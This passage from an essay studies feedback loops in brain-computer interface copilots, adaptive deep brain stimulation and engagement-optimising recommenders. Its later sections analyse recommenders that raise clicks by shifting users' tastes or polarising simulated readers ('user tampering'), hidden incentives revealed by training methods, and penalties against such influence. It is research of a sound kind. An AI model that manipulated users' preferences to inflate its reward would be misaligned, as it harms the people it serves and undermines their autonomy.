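A better test would give people goals that are unlikely under the copilot's model, or ask them to change their minds halfway through a movement. Experimenters could record how often people reach the new goal and how long they take to override the copilot. A separate stop signal would help, as would a copilot that gives way when the person keeps pushing in another direction. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* lists environments with unknown targets as a subject for future research. The University of Illinois' *AI-Powered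 Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025) reports that Lee expects copilots based on more general models to infer people's intentions much better. This should make wrong guesses rarer, but people may also watch less closely for them.

Another approach lets people choose how much help they get. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a kitchen system in which several people can direct robots through brain signals, muscle signals and eye movements. The system offers assisted remote control, shared control and full automation. Douglas and colleagues argue that highly automated systems reduce people's sense of empowerment, a loss that success rates would not measure.

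### Where the goal comes from

Orsborn and Carmena list what experimenters define when they build a brain–computer interface: the neural activity it uses, the mapping from that activity to the device, the variables the user controls, and the feedback the user gets. The user's goal comes from the task. For example, Ganguly and Carmena gave their monkeys a drink for reaching a target, whether the decoder was ordinary or shuffled. The animals' neural activity changed a good deal, but there is no sign that their goal did.

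In De Santis's simulations, the interface does not know what the user is trying to do, and the simulated user is rewarded only for efficient movements. De Santis found that, with nothing in the model to represent a task, such a user could learn to move along a single line. The interface would then pass on every movement, but the user could no longer reach most of the screen. De Santis had to add a constraint on the user's movements to stand in for the demands of a real task.

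A copilot acts partly on its own estimate of the person's goal, so it can take them to a target they did not choose. This changes the outcome, but not necessarily what the person wants. Someone who uses a copilot for months might start to favour goals that it recognises easily, at first to save effort and later perhaps out of preference. Like the bar experiments, studies that assign people their targets can't detect such a shift.

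## Choosing the signal and holding the target in closed-loop brain stimulation

A person steering a cursor can see it miss and correct the next movement, but someone whose brain implant sets its own current may notice a bad setting only as stiffness or an unwanted movement. In deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, surgeons place electrodes in a small structure that helps to control movement, and a battery-powered unit sends pulses through them. Conventional stimulation keeps the current constant. Adaptive stimulation also uses the electrodes to record beta activity, a brain rhythm linked to slow, stiff movement, and changes the current when beta crosses a threshold.

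BCI, Decoded's *Neurotech has a timing problem* (2026) dates the US approval of adaptive deep brain stimulation for Medtronic's implants to 20 February 2025. Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)* explains that a clinician chooses the signal to track, the thresholds and the limits on the current, and the device works within those settings. The device adjusts the current throughout the day, but it does not learn from the results. It keeps applying the same rule, even if that rule serves the patient badly, until a clinician reprograms it.

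### How the device sets the current

Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe the two control rules used in ADAPT-PD, the first large trial of adaptive stimulation at home. With a single threshold, the current goes to its upper limit when beta is above the threshold and to its lower limit when beta is below it, taking 250 milliseconds each way. This rule is meant to shorten the long bursts of beta that accompany symptoms. With two thresholds, the current rises gradually while beta is above the upper one, falls gradually while beta is below the lower one, and stays constant in between. A rise takes 2.5 minutes and a fall takes 5, so this rule follows the slower changes in beta between doses of medication.

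A small model with invented numbers shows what the two-threshold rule does. Suppose the device's beta reading is

b = s − 10I

where I is the current in milliamps (mA) and s is what the reading would be without stimulation. The thresholds are 12 and 18, and the clinician has limited the current to between 2.1 and 2.9 mA. With s = 40 and I = 2.5, the reading is 15 and the current stays put. When the patient's medication wears off, s rises to 46 and the reading to 21, so the device raises the current to 2.8, which brings the reading back to 18. The next dose returns s to 40. The reading falls to 12, which is not below the lower threshold, so the current stays at 2.8 instead of going back to 2.5.

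At s = 40, any current from 2.2 to 2.8 mA satisfies the rule, and which one the patient gets depends partly on what happened earlier in the day. One of those currents might be better for the patient's speech or walking, but the rule doesn't include either.

The thresholds come from the patient's recordings. Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, set up the two-threshold mode for eight people. Following the manufacturer's guidance, they started from the 25th and 75th percentiles of each person's daytime beta over several days. Those percentiles describe the person's usual range under continuous stimulation, which may not be healthy, so the clinicians adjusted the thresholds according to how the person was doing. The final upper thresholds ranged from 225 to 3,160 on the device's scale, and each patient needed about eight programming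 visits on average.

An adaptive device is not designed to push beta as low as possible. *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Cui, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed one man through four weeks each of adaptive and continuous stimulation. On the adaptive setting, his average current was about 7.5% lower and his daytime beta was worse (higher), but clinicians rated his movement about the same.

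### When the reading is misleading

Beta is a fairly loose proxy for symptoms. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, report that beta explains 17% to 20% of the variation in symptom severity between patients. They point out that this figure doesn't measure how well beta follows changes within one patient, which is what the device relies on. But they also note that beta does not track tremor and that some patients have no clear beta signal.

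The reading can also be wrong, because movement can create electrical artefacts that the device registers as beta. The device then raises the current, which can worsen dyskinesia, the involuntary movements that too much medication or stimulation can cause. Those movements can produce more artefacts. In the study by Busch and colleagues, four of the eight patients had periods of dyskinesia even though the current seemed to be adapting properly. In one patient, a clinic test confirmed that artefacts caused most of the rise in the reading during walking.

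In the model, each extra milliamp normally lowers the reading by 10 units. If it also adds 15 units of movement artefact, the reading rises by 5 and the loop runs away, with the device increasing the current until it reaches the limit. If it adds only 6, the reading still falls, and the loop settles at a higher current than the patient needs. Busch and colleagues dealt with the problem by sensing from the side of the brain less prone to artefacts, lowering the upper limit on the current, and making the device wait 3.6 seconds before responding.

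Missing a signal causes the opposite failure. In Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a patient who had long championed the technology describes weeks in which his implant often dropped to its lowest permitted current because it detected too little beta activity. That current suited him when he was asleep. The device could not distinguish a brain that needed less stimulation from a recording that had missed the signal.

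Clinicians reduce the damage from such errors by keeping the current within a narrow range. In some earlier studies the current could fall to zero, and in at least one of them patients' symptoms occasionally returned, so the ADAPT-PD clinicians set each patient's lower limit at a current that still worked. *Programming Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in the Clinic* (Herrington, Beudel and colleagues, 2024) gives the resulting ranges for 68 people who reached the programming stage. They seem to come from two groups in the trial, so they are not the same 68 as in the main results. The gap between the limits averaged 0.8 mA in the single-threshold mode and 0.9 mA in the two-threshold mode, about a third of the mean current. In the study by Busch and colleagues it was 0.58 mA.

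The clinician sets most of the dose, and the device varies the rest. This makes a faulty reading less dangerous but also limits the benefit adaptation can add.

### Adaptive against continuous stimulation

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of ADAPT-PD. The trial enrolled 68 people who were already stable on continuous stimulation. Forty-five used adaptive stimulation at home for a month or two, and 30 of them tried both adaptive modes in random order without knowing which was which. Conference abstracts therefore call the trial randomised, but Bronte-Stewart and colleagues call it nonrandomised. Their description is the right one for comparing adaptive with continuous stimulation, because everyone received continuous stimulation first and knew when they switched to adaptive.

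Patients kept diaries of their "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia, the hours when their symptoms were well controlled and involuntary movements didn't trouble them. The trial aimed for at least half of them to lose no more than a set amount of this time. The researchers originally set that amount at one standard deviation, and later added a limit of two hours a day. By the later standard, 91% of the 40 people who used two thresholds stayed within the limit, as did 79% of the 35 who used one. This standard was lenient, since someone who lost an hour and fifty minutes a day would have met it.

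According to Medtronic, which sponsored the trial, patients gained an average of 1.3 hours of good time a day with two thresholds and 0.6 hours with one. Koeglsperger and colleagues say that reprogramming a continuous stimulator typically brings gains of similar size. Patients had up to 60 days of adjustments before the adaptive stage, so some of the improvement may have come from extra attention to their settings. Medtronic acknowledges that the trial cannot establish that adaptive stimulation is superior.

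The trial gives better evidence that people can tolerate adaptive stimulation. All but one of the side effects from stimulation resolved during the set-up period, and 44 of the 45 people who reached the home stage chose to continue. People agreed less on whether the mode with one threshold or two was better. Medtronic reports that 11 people preferred two thresholds, 10 preferred one, and seven had no preference or did not know, whereas Koeglsperger and colleagues report that 17 of 27 favoured two. In Herrington and colleagues' larger group, 35 people continued with two thresholds and 24 with one.

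Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though they recorded less good time on it in their diaries. They suggest that these patients may have valued steadier symptoms or a greater sense of control. Patients may also have expected the newer treatment to be better. Both the diary and the choice come from the patient, so asking patients what they want does not by itself settle which of the two should guide the device.

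Smaller studies have not settled whether adaptive stimulation is better than continuous stimulation. In the study by Busch and colleagues, average well-being rose from 5.9 to 6.7 points and six of the eight patients stayed on adaptive stimulation, but the patients knew which treatment they were getting. *Chronic adaptive versus conventional DBS response patterns in Parkinson's disease* describes a double-blind trial in which nine people had a month of each treatment. It found no significant difference, though time with good control tended to favour continuous stimulation, while dyskinesia and motor scores tended to favour adaptive. Nine people are too few to rule out a useful benefit for some patients, but the result suggests caution about gains that appear only when patients know which treatment they are getting.

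#### Choosing another signal

A signal other than beta might work better. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues (2024) ran a blinded crossover trial with four men and looked for signals related to each man's own symptoms. Koeglsperger and colleagues explain that the stimulator followed gamma, a rhythm that is faster than beta and tracked the effects of medication better. The men spent less time with bothersome symptoms, and their other symptoms did not get worse.

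Adjusting stimulation during walking requires an even faster signal. Louie, Balakid and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson’s disease*, switched the current between its usual level and half that level within each step. In five patients, they searched several recording sites and many frequency bands for the signal that best showed when the leg on the opposite side of the body was swinging. The best signal differed between patients, and even between the two sides of one patient's brain.

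Three of the five people then compared continuous stimulation with two adaptive settings at home, without knowing which setting was on. They reported fewer falls when the current rose during leg swing (odds ratio 4.35, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 20.22). One of the three never fell under any setting, so this result comes from only two people. Stiffness ratings were worse with both adaptive settings, largely because of the third person, and freezing did not change overall. The search had found a good signal for leg swing, but the researchers still had to decide how the current should respond to it and how to weigh falls against stiffness.

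Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026), in *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease*, changed the current according to what the patient was doing. Some patients walked better with more stimulation and others with less, according to Stimulating Brains' *Making DBS Respond to Everyday Movement*. Even if a device detected walking perfectly, someone would still need to set whether it raises or lowers the current for each patient.

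### How the brain changes in return

Patients can learn to alter the signal that an adaptive device follows. In 2020, He and colleagues showed people with Parkinson's disease an on-screen ball whose movement depended on their beta activity. People learned to reduce their beta, and then reacted faster when cued to move. But in people who already had tremor, successfully reducing beta was associated with stronger tremor. An adaptive stimulator that follows beta would have responded to the drop by delivering less current.

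This shows that a brain can bring the proxy into range while a symptom the patient cares about gets worse. It does not show that this happens in daily life, where patients have no live display to practise with. Beta also changes for reasons unrelated to learning. Koeglsperger and colleagues advise waiting about four weeks after surgery before turning on adaptive stimulation, because the operation can suppress beta. Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, describe drifts over several weeks that carried beta outside the thresholds, for reasons not yet known.

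NeuroPace's responsive stimulator for epilepsy monitors the brain for patterns that a clinician has selected and responds with brief pulses. In the original trials, the median reduction in seizures grew from 44% after one year to 53% after two, and Nair and colleagues reported in 2020 that it had reached 75% after nine. Many researchers suspect that repeated stimulation gradually reorganises the brain, because a device that only interrupted each seizure should have worked about as well in the first year as in the ninth. In 2021, Khambhati and colleagues found that changes in how activity was coordinated across patients' brain networks predicted who would improve.

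But clinicians were also learning, and they adjusted the detection settings over the years. Patients who were doing badly may also have been more likely to leave the study. Fleeting and colleagues report a later study of 324 patients in which the median reduction had already reached 82% after three years. The patients in the two studies may have differed, but slow change in the brain cannot easily explain why the later group did better in three years than the earlier group had in nine. Part of the reason is probably that clinicians already knew how to program the device. For Parkinson's disease, Koeglsperger and colleagues find no evidence yet that adaptive stimulation has lasting effects on the brain beyond those of continuous stimulation.

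#### Stimulators that learn

If the stimulator also learned, both sides would adapt. In 2019, Rao proposed such a device, a "neural co-processor" with two artificial neural networks. One turns recorded brain activity into a pattern of stimulation. The other learns to predict how the person will behave after a given pattern, and the first uses those predictions to find changes in stimulation that would reduce the error. The second network has to keep learning as the brain changes.

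Bryan, Jiang and Rao tested this design in 2023 on a simulated brain network that controlled grasping. After they damaged the network to imitate a stroke, the co-processor restored 75% to 90% of the lost function. Because they tested it only in simulation, they knew the correct movement on every attempt and could run as many attempts as they liked.

Simpler forms of learning have reached patients. Also in 2023, Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a controller on earlier recordings, then tested it on four people with Parkinson's disease during clinic visits. It controlled symptoms about as well as continuous stimulation and used less energy. Fleeting and colleagues describe fitting a statistical model of how settings affect a walking score, then using the model to choose each patient's settings. Here the learning happens during programming, and the researchers decide what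 the score includes.

A learning stimulator would need an objective, and patients' own ratings are an obvious candidate. A patient with Parkinson's disease might rate a setting highly because they can walk properly again, but stimulating a part of the brain that affects mood might raise the rating by making everything seem better.

### When stimulation affects the judgement used to tune it

Stimulation can change a decision while someone is making it. Fleeting and colleagues describe an experiment in which nine people with Parkinson's disease played a betting card game. When a slow brain rhythm called theta rose well above its resting level, the device stimulated the brain for one second. People took fewer risks with the stimulation than without it. The experiment does not show that their attitude to risk changed outside the game. But choosing a new setting for an implant is also a decision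 about risk, so the current setting could influence that choice.

The clearest case of a loop that went wrong involved a stimulator that the patient adjusted herself, not an adaptive device. In 1986, Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with chronic pain and an electrode in her thalamus who discovered that stimulation also produced erotic sensations and began to use it compulsively. At the worst point she stimulated herself all day, despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat, and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current.

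The woman closed the loop herself, because each burst of stimulation changed how she felt, and how she felt led to the next burst. An algorithm that learned from her use of the dial would have inferred that she wanted more stimulation. Her behaviour conflicted with at least some of her considered wishes, since at times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back a short while later.

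In 2012, Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins described a less extreme case. A 33-year-old man had an implant in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, to treat obsessive–compulsive disorder and anxiety. He felt happier as his clinicians raised the voltage during testing, until at the highest setting the feeling overwhelmed him. They agreed on a setting in the middle. The next day he asked for a slightly higher voltage because he wanted to be a little happier, and the clinician refused.

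His request is harder to dismiss than the woman's because he was calm, asked for a small increase, and had recognised that the highest voltage was too much. Stimulation had not simply made him want as much as possible. The two cases show that a patient's satisfaction with a setting can be partly an effect of that setting, though they do not show how often such requests occur.

In 2016, Klein, Goering and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had received deep brain stimulation for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder about future devices that would adjust themselves. Their concerns included control over the device and whether their feelings would still be their own. One had begun to wonder which feelings came from the depression and which from the stimulator. In a 2017 paper, Goering and colleagues argued that needing help does not in itself reduce a person's agency, since people often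 rely on friends and family to help them act as they want to. On this view, a stimulator can support or undermine its user's agency, depending on how it works and whether the user can respond to it.

In 2017, Gilbert and colleagues interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's disease. Some felt estranged from themselves after surgery, and others felt they had got part of themselves back. Fleeting and colleagues describe later research in which patients said stimulation had restored personal characteristics they valued. In a separate study, Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six people whose implants warned them of seizures but did not stimulate the brain. One had come to regard the device as part of herself and felt she had lost herself when surgeons removed it. A device can therefore affect how people see themselves even if it only gives warnings.

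### Who should hold the set point

Patients have information that nobody else has. In the Stimulating Brains interview, Moraud, one of the researchers on the activity study, describes a patient who used to turn up his stimulation by hand because he walked better that way. Koeglsperger and colleagues cite studies in which patients reliably guided the programming of their stimulators with simple rating scales. Patients are also present when the stimulation goes wrong. The man whose implant kept dropping to its night-time current had to live with limits set at his last clinic visit.

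But patients may not notice every effect of stimulation. Too much current can slur speech, and a relative may recognise a change in mood or impulsiveness before the patient does. This is a good reason to measure those effects and ask the family about them, but a weaker reason for the clinician to make the final choice. Even when everyone knows the effects, someone has to decide whether steadier hands are worth less clear speech, and it is the patient who will live with that decision.

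Clinicians have a different advantage because the current does not run through their own brains. They can also compare a patient with many others and remember what the patient wanted before the operation. But they depend heavily on what the patient tells them, so stimulation that changes those reports can also change the clinician's decision. Clinicians also have their own preferences, such as fewer visits or longer battery life. The clinician who refused to make the man with the accumbens implant a little happier was relying partly on a view about how happy a person ought to be.

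No stimulation setting gives patients a neutral position from which to judge the others. Severe depression can distort judgement at least as much as stimulation does, and a person who sees no point in treatment may be very glad of it later. Always deferring to what patients wanted before stimulation would let the illness influence the decision, just as the device would influence it if their wishes during stimulation always prevailed.

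A better test is whether the preference survives a change of setting. If a patient asks for more current while on a high setting, the clinician could return to the lower setting for a few days and ask again. If the patient still wants the increase, remembers what it was like and can explain what it made possible, they have probably learned something about what suits them. If the wish disappears whenever the current goes down, it is more likely to be an effect of the current. The test is imperfect because going back can be unpleasant, and patients may ask for more current to escape the discomfort. Blinding would help where patients cannot feel the difference. Syfrah lists a Parkinson's disease trial with a similar design. Each patient tries three settings at home without knowing which is which: the original continuous setting, an improved continuous setting and an adaptive one. The main outcome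 is the patient's final preference.

Patients could also set rules in advance, as the woman with the thalamic electrode tried to do when she asked her family to limit her access. A written agreement would have given her family firmer grounds for refusing when she demanded the device back. But people can learn from treatment that their earlier fears were mistaken, so such an agreement needs a review date.

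In practice, authority can be divided so that the clinician sets the outer limits, the device adjusts the current within them, and the patient can choose among settings or return to continuous stimulation. Fleeting and colleagues recommend learning from the first defibrillator for use by bystanders, in which separate hardware limited the energy of the shock whatever the algorithm decided. Such limits bound a controller's authority, which is also an option for overseeing AI systems. They protect against an excessive dose, but the man with the accumbens implant asked for a voltage that his clinicians had already tested, so a safety limit on current would not have settled whether to grant his request.

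How much freedom patients should have to adjust their stimulation depends on what it affects. When it mainly affects movement, patients can usually judge the result and reverse a mistake, so it makes sense to give them a wide range of settings. When it acts on mood or reward, it can also change how they judge the result. In that case, patients should still have the main say in what the treatment is for, but clinicians should not act on a request to raise the limits until the patient has repeated it on a lower setting.

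## Checking whether a recommender gains by changing its users

Clinicians who stimulate a part of the brain that affects mood know they are changing the patient. The engineers behind a recommender may only want more clicks, and may not notice if the recommender gets them by changing its users. Suppose a video service starts recommending gardening videos, and over a few months the share of these recommendations that people click rises from 40% to 80%.

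The service may have learned a taste that people already had. If people always clicked 80% of videos about vegetables and none about flowers, they would click 40% of an even mix, and the service could double that rate by dropping the flower videos.

The recommender may also have changed its own data without changing anyone's taste. If half the users click 80% of gardening videos and the rest click none, the average is again 40%. When the users who click none get bored and leave, the average rises to 80%.

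Or the same people may now click 80% of the same videos, because they have come to like gardening or have learned what the videos are like. Most formal models treat both as a change of taste.

### A feed that earns more by changing a taste

Suppose a feed that optimizes for clicks shows one person either item X or item Y at each step. When shown Y, the person clicks it with a probability of 0.50. They click X with a probability of 0.40 at first, and each showing of X raises that probability by 0.05, up to 0.80.

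A feed that maximises the next click always shows Y, so the person never sees X and their taste doesn't change. A feed that plans further ahead also accounts for how showing X now would affect later clicks.

| Showings planned | Expected clicks, always Y | Expected clicks, always X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.15 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 14.20 |

The first two showings of X lose 0.15 clicks compared with Y, and the fourth and fifth gain them back. Once the horizon passes five showings, X is the better plan. The feed's objective is still to get clicks, with no instruction to change users.

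Engineers with a simulated user can test for this incentive by training the feed twice, once with the user's taste free to change and once with it fixed. With X fixed at 0.40, even a feed that plans twenty steps ahead shows Y. The two plans differ only because of the effect on taste. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use essentially this comparison to define when a recommender exploits its influence over users.

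In 2024, Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result. In their setting, people have two possible ways of evaluating things, and the system can irreversibly switch them from the first to the second with one action. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it could by never switching them, then switching them is optimal over a long enough horizon.

Shortening the recommender's planning horizon does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the feed less, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

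### When the training method reveals the incentive

A system can also start to exploit its influence even if its stated objective stays the same. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden when a system could raise its score by acting on it but does not learn to do so. They looked for changes in training that would reveal such incentives.

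In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point, whatever it chooses then. Cooperating brings more reward in the long run, but the researchers set the program to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it did.

They then added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The programs now often cooperated, because those that had cooperated earlier were benefiting from it when the programs were compared, so selection favoured them.

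Even without this selection, Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, failed the test in three of five runs. It was also set to ignore future rewards, yet it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it rarely switched actions, its experience was mostly cooperation after cooperation, which scores 0, and defection after defection, which scores −½. Its estimates therefore credited the current action with reward that the previous action had produced.

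Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender trained only to predict clicks. They programmed the simulated readers to become more interested in whatever topic it put at the top, and to come back more often if they liked the top article. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests move faster and further and the mix of readers change faster. Because the researchers chose how the readers would respond, the experiment is not evidence of how real readers respond, but it does show that changing the training method can increase the shift in users even when the measure of success stays the same.

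One safeguard tries to remove the incentive by moving each program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another program gets any later benefit from its actions. This worked well in simple tests but not in a news recommender, so engineers can't assume a safeguard that passes a small test will work on a feed.

### A recommender that polarised its simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that did plan ahead. It showed each simulated reader 30 political articles, choosing each one from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. One moderately left-wing reader started with a 30% chance of clicking on a left-wing article, 25% for a centrist one and 10% for a right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side raised a reader's chance of later clicking on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule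 on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, but simplified it heavily.

The recommender learned through Q-learning. With left-wing readers, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. The recommender had no way to polarise the centrist reader in the simulation, and it mostly showed that reader centrist articles.

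A much simpler recommender earned a similar number of clicks by choosing at random for the first ten articles and then staying with the source that had done best. The polarising strategy therefore had little or no advantage, yet training repeatedly produced it. Auditors who look only for an unusual jump in engagement could miss a recommender like this.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a recommender increasing its reward by changing its users. Unlike reward tampering, it leaves the formula that counts clicks intact, so protecting the formula doesn't prevent it. Their causal diagram shows only that the incentive to tamper could exist. Their simulation shows that a standard learning method can find that incentive, though the simulated world was designed to contain it.

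### Accurate predictions about people who have changed

A recommender can affect the data it learns from even without a long-term plan. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues coined the term "performative prediction" for the general problem of predictions that change what they predict. They defined a model as performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its own use produces the same model.

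Suppose a feed ranks a post higher when it predicts more clicks, and the post's actual click rate is 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the predicted rate. Starting from p = 0.2, retraining gives 0.3, 0.35, and 0.375, gradually approaching 0.4. Each round halves the remaining error because changing the prediction changes the click rate by only half as much. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if predictions affect the data weakly and smoothly enough and the measure of error is well behaved.

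Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call those restrictions on influence "patently false in practice". They fail whenever someone acts because a prediction crosses a cut-off. Suppose a site adds a warning to any post it predicts at least half of readers will share, and 60% of readers share a particular post without the warning but only 30% share it with the warning. No single prediction is stable, because any prediction of 50% or more triggers the warning and is then too high, while any lower prediction leaves the warning off and is too low.

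The site can still reach a stable mixture of predictions. If it predicts exactly 50% a third of the time and just under 50% otherwise, sharing averages 50%, and no fixed prediction would have been noticeably more accurate on the same data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, without any assumption about how people respond, that a version of retraining reaches such mixtures. This version fits each new model to the whole history of data, then picks one of the resulting models at random.

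Farina and Perdomo prove that a different procedure needs far fewer releases than earlier methods. For a model with d parameters and a tolerated error of ε, the number of releases grows roughly as d log(1/ε) instead of polynomially in 1/ε. This matters to a large platform that can collect plenty of data every day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

But we can't tell from stability whether the users are better off. In the example with X and Y, a feed that maximises the next click can settle into either of two stable arrangements. It will keep showing Y if the person has never seen X, or X if some earlier system has already raised X to 0.80.

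Accuracy can also be a poor guide. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that it is always possible to make predictions that are right on average, even when they affect the outcome, but that such predictions can explain none of the variation in what happens. If people click exactly as often as a system predicts, for example, any prediction is right on average. A prediction of 50% leaves every click as uncertain as a coin toss. A prediction of 100% makes everyone click and is never wrong, so a system scored on accuracy would do best by making people predictable.

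Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a recommender designed as if users' tastes were fixed, when in fact its recommendations change them. They derive equations for its average behaviour in the long run and find that, under certain conditions, it still learns the population's preferences correctly. But it can also polarise users if it mostly repeats what seems to work and seldom tries anything else. A recommender can therefore predict correctly what people like now even if it has changed what they like.

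### Predicting the shift and penalising it

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating what a recommender would do to people's preferences before releasing it. Their method has five steps.

1. Engineers collect records of what past users saw and what they chose, preferably under many different recommenders.
2. They train a neural network to infer a person's current preferences from that history. Since nobody can observe preferences, the engineers have to assume a choice model, a formula for how likely someone with given preferences is to pick each item. They adjust the network until its inferred preferences make the recorded choices likely.
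3. They simulate the new recommender. It offers a list, the simulated person chooses from it, and the network uses that choice to update its estimate of their preferences. Repeating this gives a predicted path.
4. They compare the path with a baseline that they consider safe. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines: the person's initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random.
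5. They train the recommender again with an objective that also counts how well its choices suit the baseline preferences.

In the example with X and Y, a simple penalty would subtract clicks from the feed's score in proportion to how far it moves the probability of clicking X. Always showing X moves that probability by 0.40 and gets 4.2 more clicks over twenty showings than always showing Y. Since 4.2 ÷ 0.40 = 10.5, any penalty above 10.5 clicks per unit removes the incentive. At a penalty of 11, for example, X scores 14.2 − 4.4 = 9.8, just under the 10 from Y. Mixing the two items doesn't raise the score above 10 either, because no mixture gains more clicks per unit of shift than always showing X.

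The right penalty depends on the number of showings, though. Over forty showings, always showing X gets 10.2 extra clicks for the same shift, so the penalty would have to exceed 25.5. A feed that keeps a user for years could gain enough from a small shift to outweigh almost any fixed one-off penalty.

Carroll and colleagues tested their method only on simulated users. They designed these users to choose less randomly under some preferences than others, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting them toward those preferences. The scores below come from recommenders trained with access to the simulated users' true behaviour.

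| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-recommender preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by leading people to items they would initially have found almost worthless. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, though few companies would consider it so.

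### Who chooses the baseline

Carroll and colleagues use the random recommender as a rough substitute for having no recommender. In the example with X and Y, it would show X about half the time, and after twenty steps the person's probability of clicking X would average about 0.79. A feed that always showed X would bring that probability to 0.80, almost exactly the baseline, while one that always showed Y would leave it at 0.40. A penalty for departing from the baseline would therefore fall on the feed that always showed Y, even though that feed had not changed the person's taste.

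The scoring rule Carroll and colleagues use has the same problem here. Always showing X is worth about 12.4 clicks and always showing Y is worth 10, when judged by the tastes the person would have had under the random recommender.

Scoring the recommender by users' initial preferences avoids this problem but counts all growth as damage. The numbers would be the same whether X was conspiracy videos or classical music. Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a similar point, that changing the story in an example can make the same influence seem desirable. They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be much use.

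In one of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would come to hate it. Tying a system to someone's initial preferences can therefore lead it to change the person and then ignore their new preferences.

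The most cautious of the eight objectives allows a policy only if every version of the person the system could produce would consider it at least as good as inaction. If inaction means continuing to show Y, X fails this test, because by the person's original taste twenty showings of X are worth 8 clicks and twenty of Y are worth 10. But the test would also rule out recommending classical music to anyone who does not yet like it, and in many cases it permits only inaction.

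In the published method, the engineers choose the baseline and decide how much it counts. They usually work for a company that profits from engagement, so users should have a say in these choices. Franklin and colleagues argue that judging which preference changes are acceptable requires considering people's preferences about their own preferences, but that a weak preference of this kind should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. The company could ask users which tastes they would like to develop and which they would rather not. It should ask before its feed starts promoting something, because the promotion may influence later answers.

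### When the preference model is wrong

Even a well-chosen baseline protects people only if the model predicts the shift correctly. Suppose the feed learns the full gain of 4.2 clicks from real clicks, but the model predicts only half of the real shift. A charge of 11 per unit then subtracts only 2.2 clicks from that gain, so the feed still chooses X. The charge would have to exceed 21 to change that choice. A model could easily make this mistake by attributing half of the rise in clicks to tastes that people already had.

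In the 2022 experiments, the learned model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the harmful one, the unpenalised long-term recommender. Its estimates for that recommender on the three measures in the table added up to 8.91, when the true total was 6.33. It estimated the value under random-recommender preferences at 2.05, when the true value was −1.09, so it predicted a benefit when there was a loss. For the penalised recommender, the estimated total was 14.87 and the true total was 16.05.

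The error was even larger for an unpenalised recommender trained inside the learned model. It scored 7.17 in the model but only 3.36 with the true users. A recommender that manipulates people probably puts them in situations that are rare in the old records, so the model has little data for predicting what they will do. Training against the model can also reward a recommender for finding the model's mistakes.

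Carroll and colleagues also tested their method with the wrong choice model. It still inferred preferences fairly well, but it predicted people's choices less accurately, which gave some warning that the model was wrong. This check is useful, but it can't detect a wrong account of people's preferences that predicts the same choices as the right one. A company could learn more by predicting the shift for a small, randomly chosen group and then releasing the recommender to that group before anyone else.

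### Users who try to steer the feed

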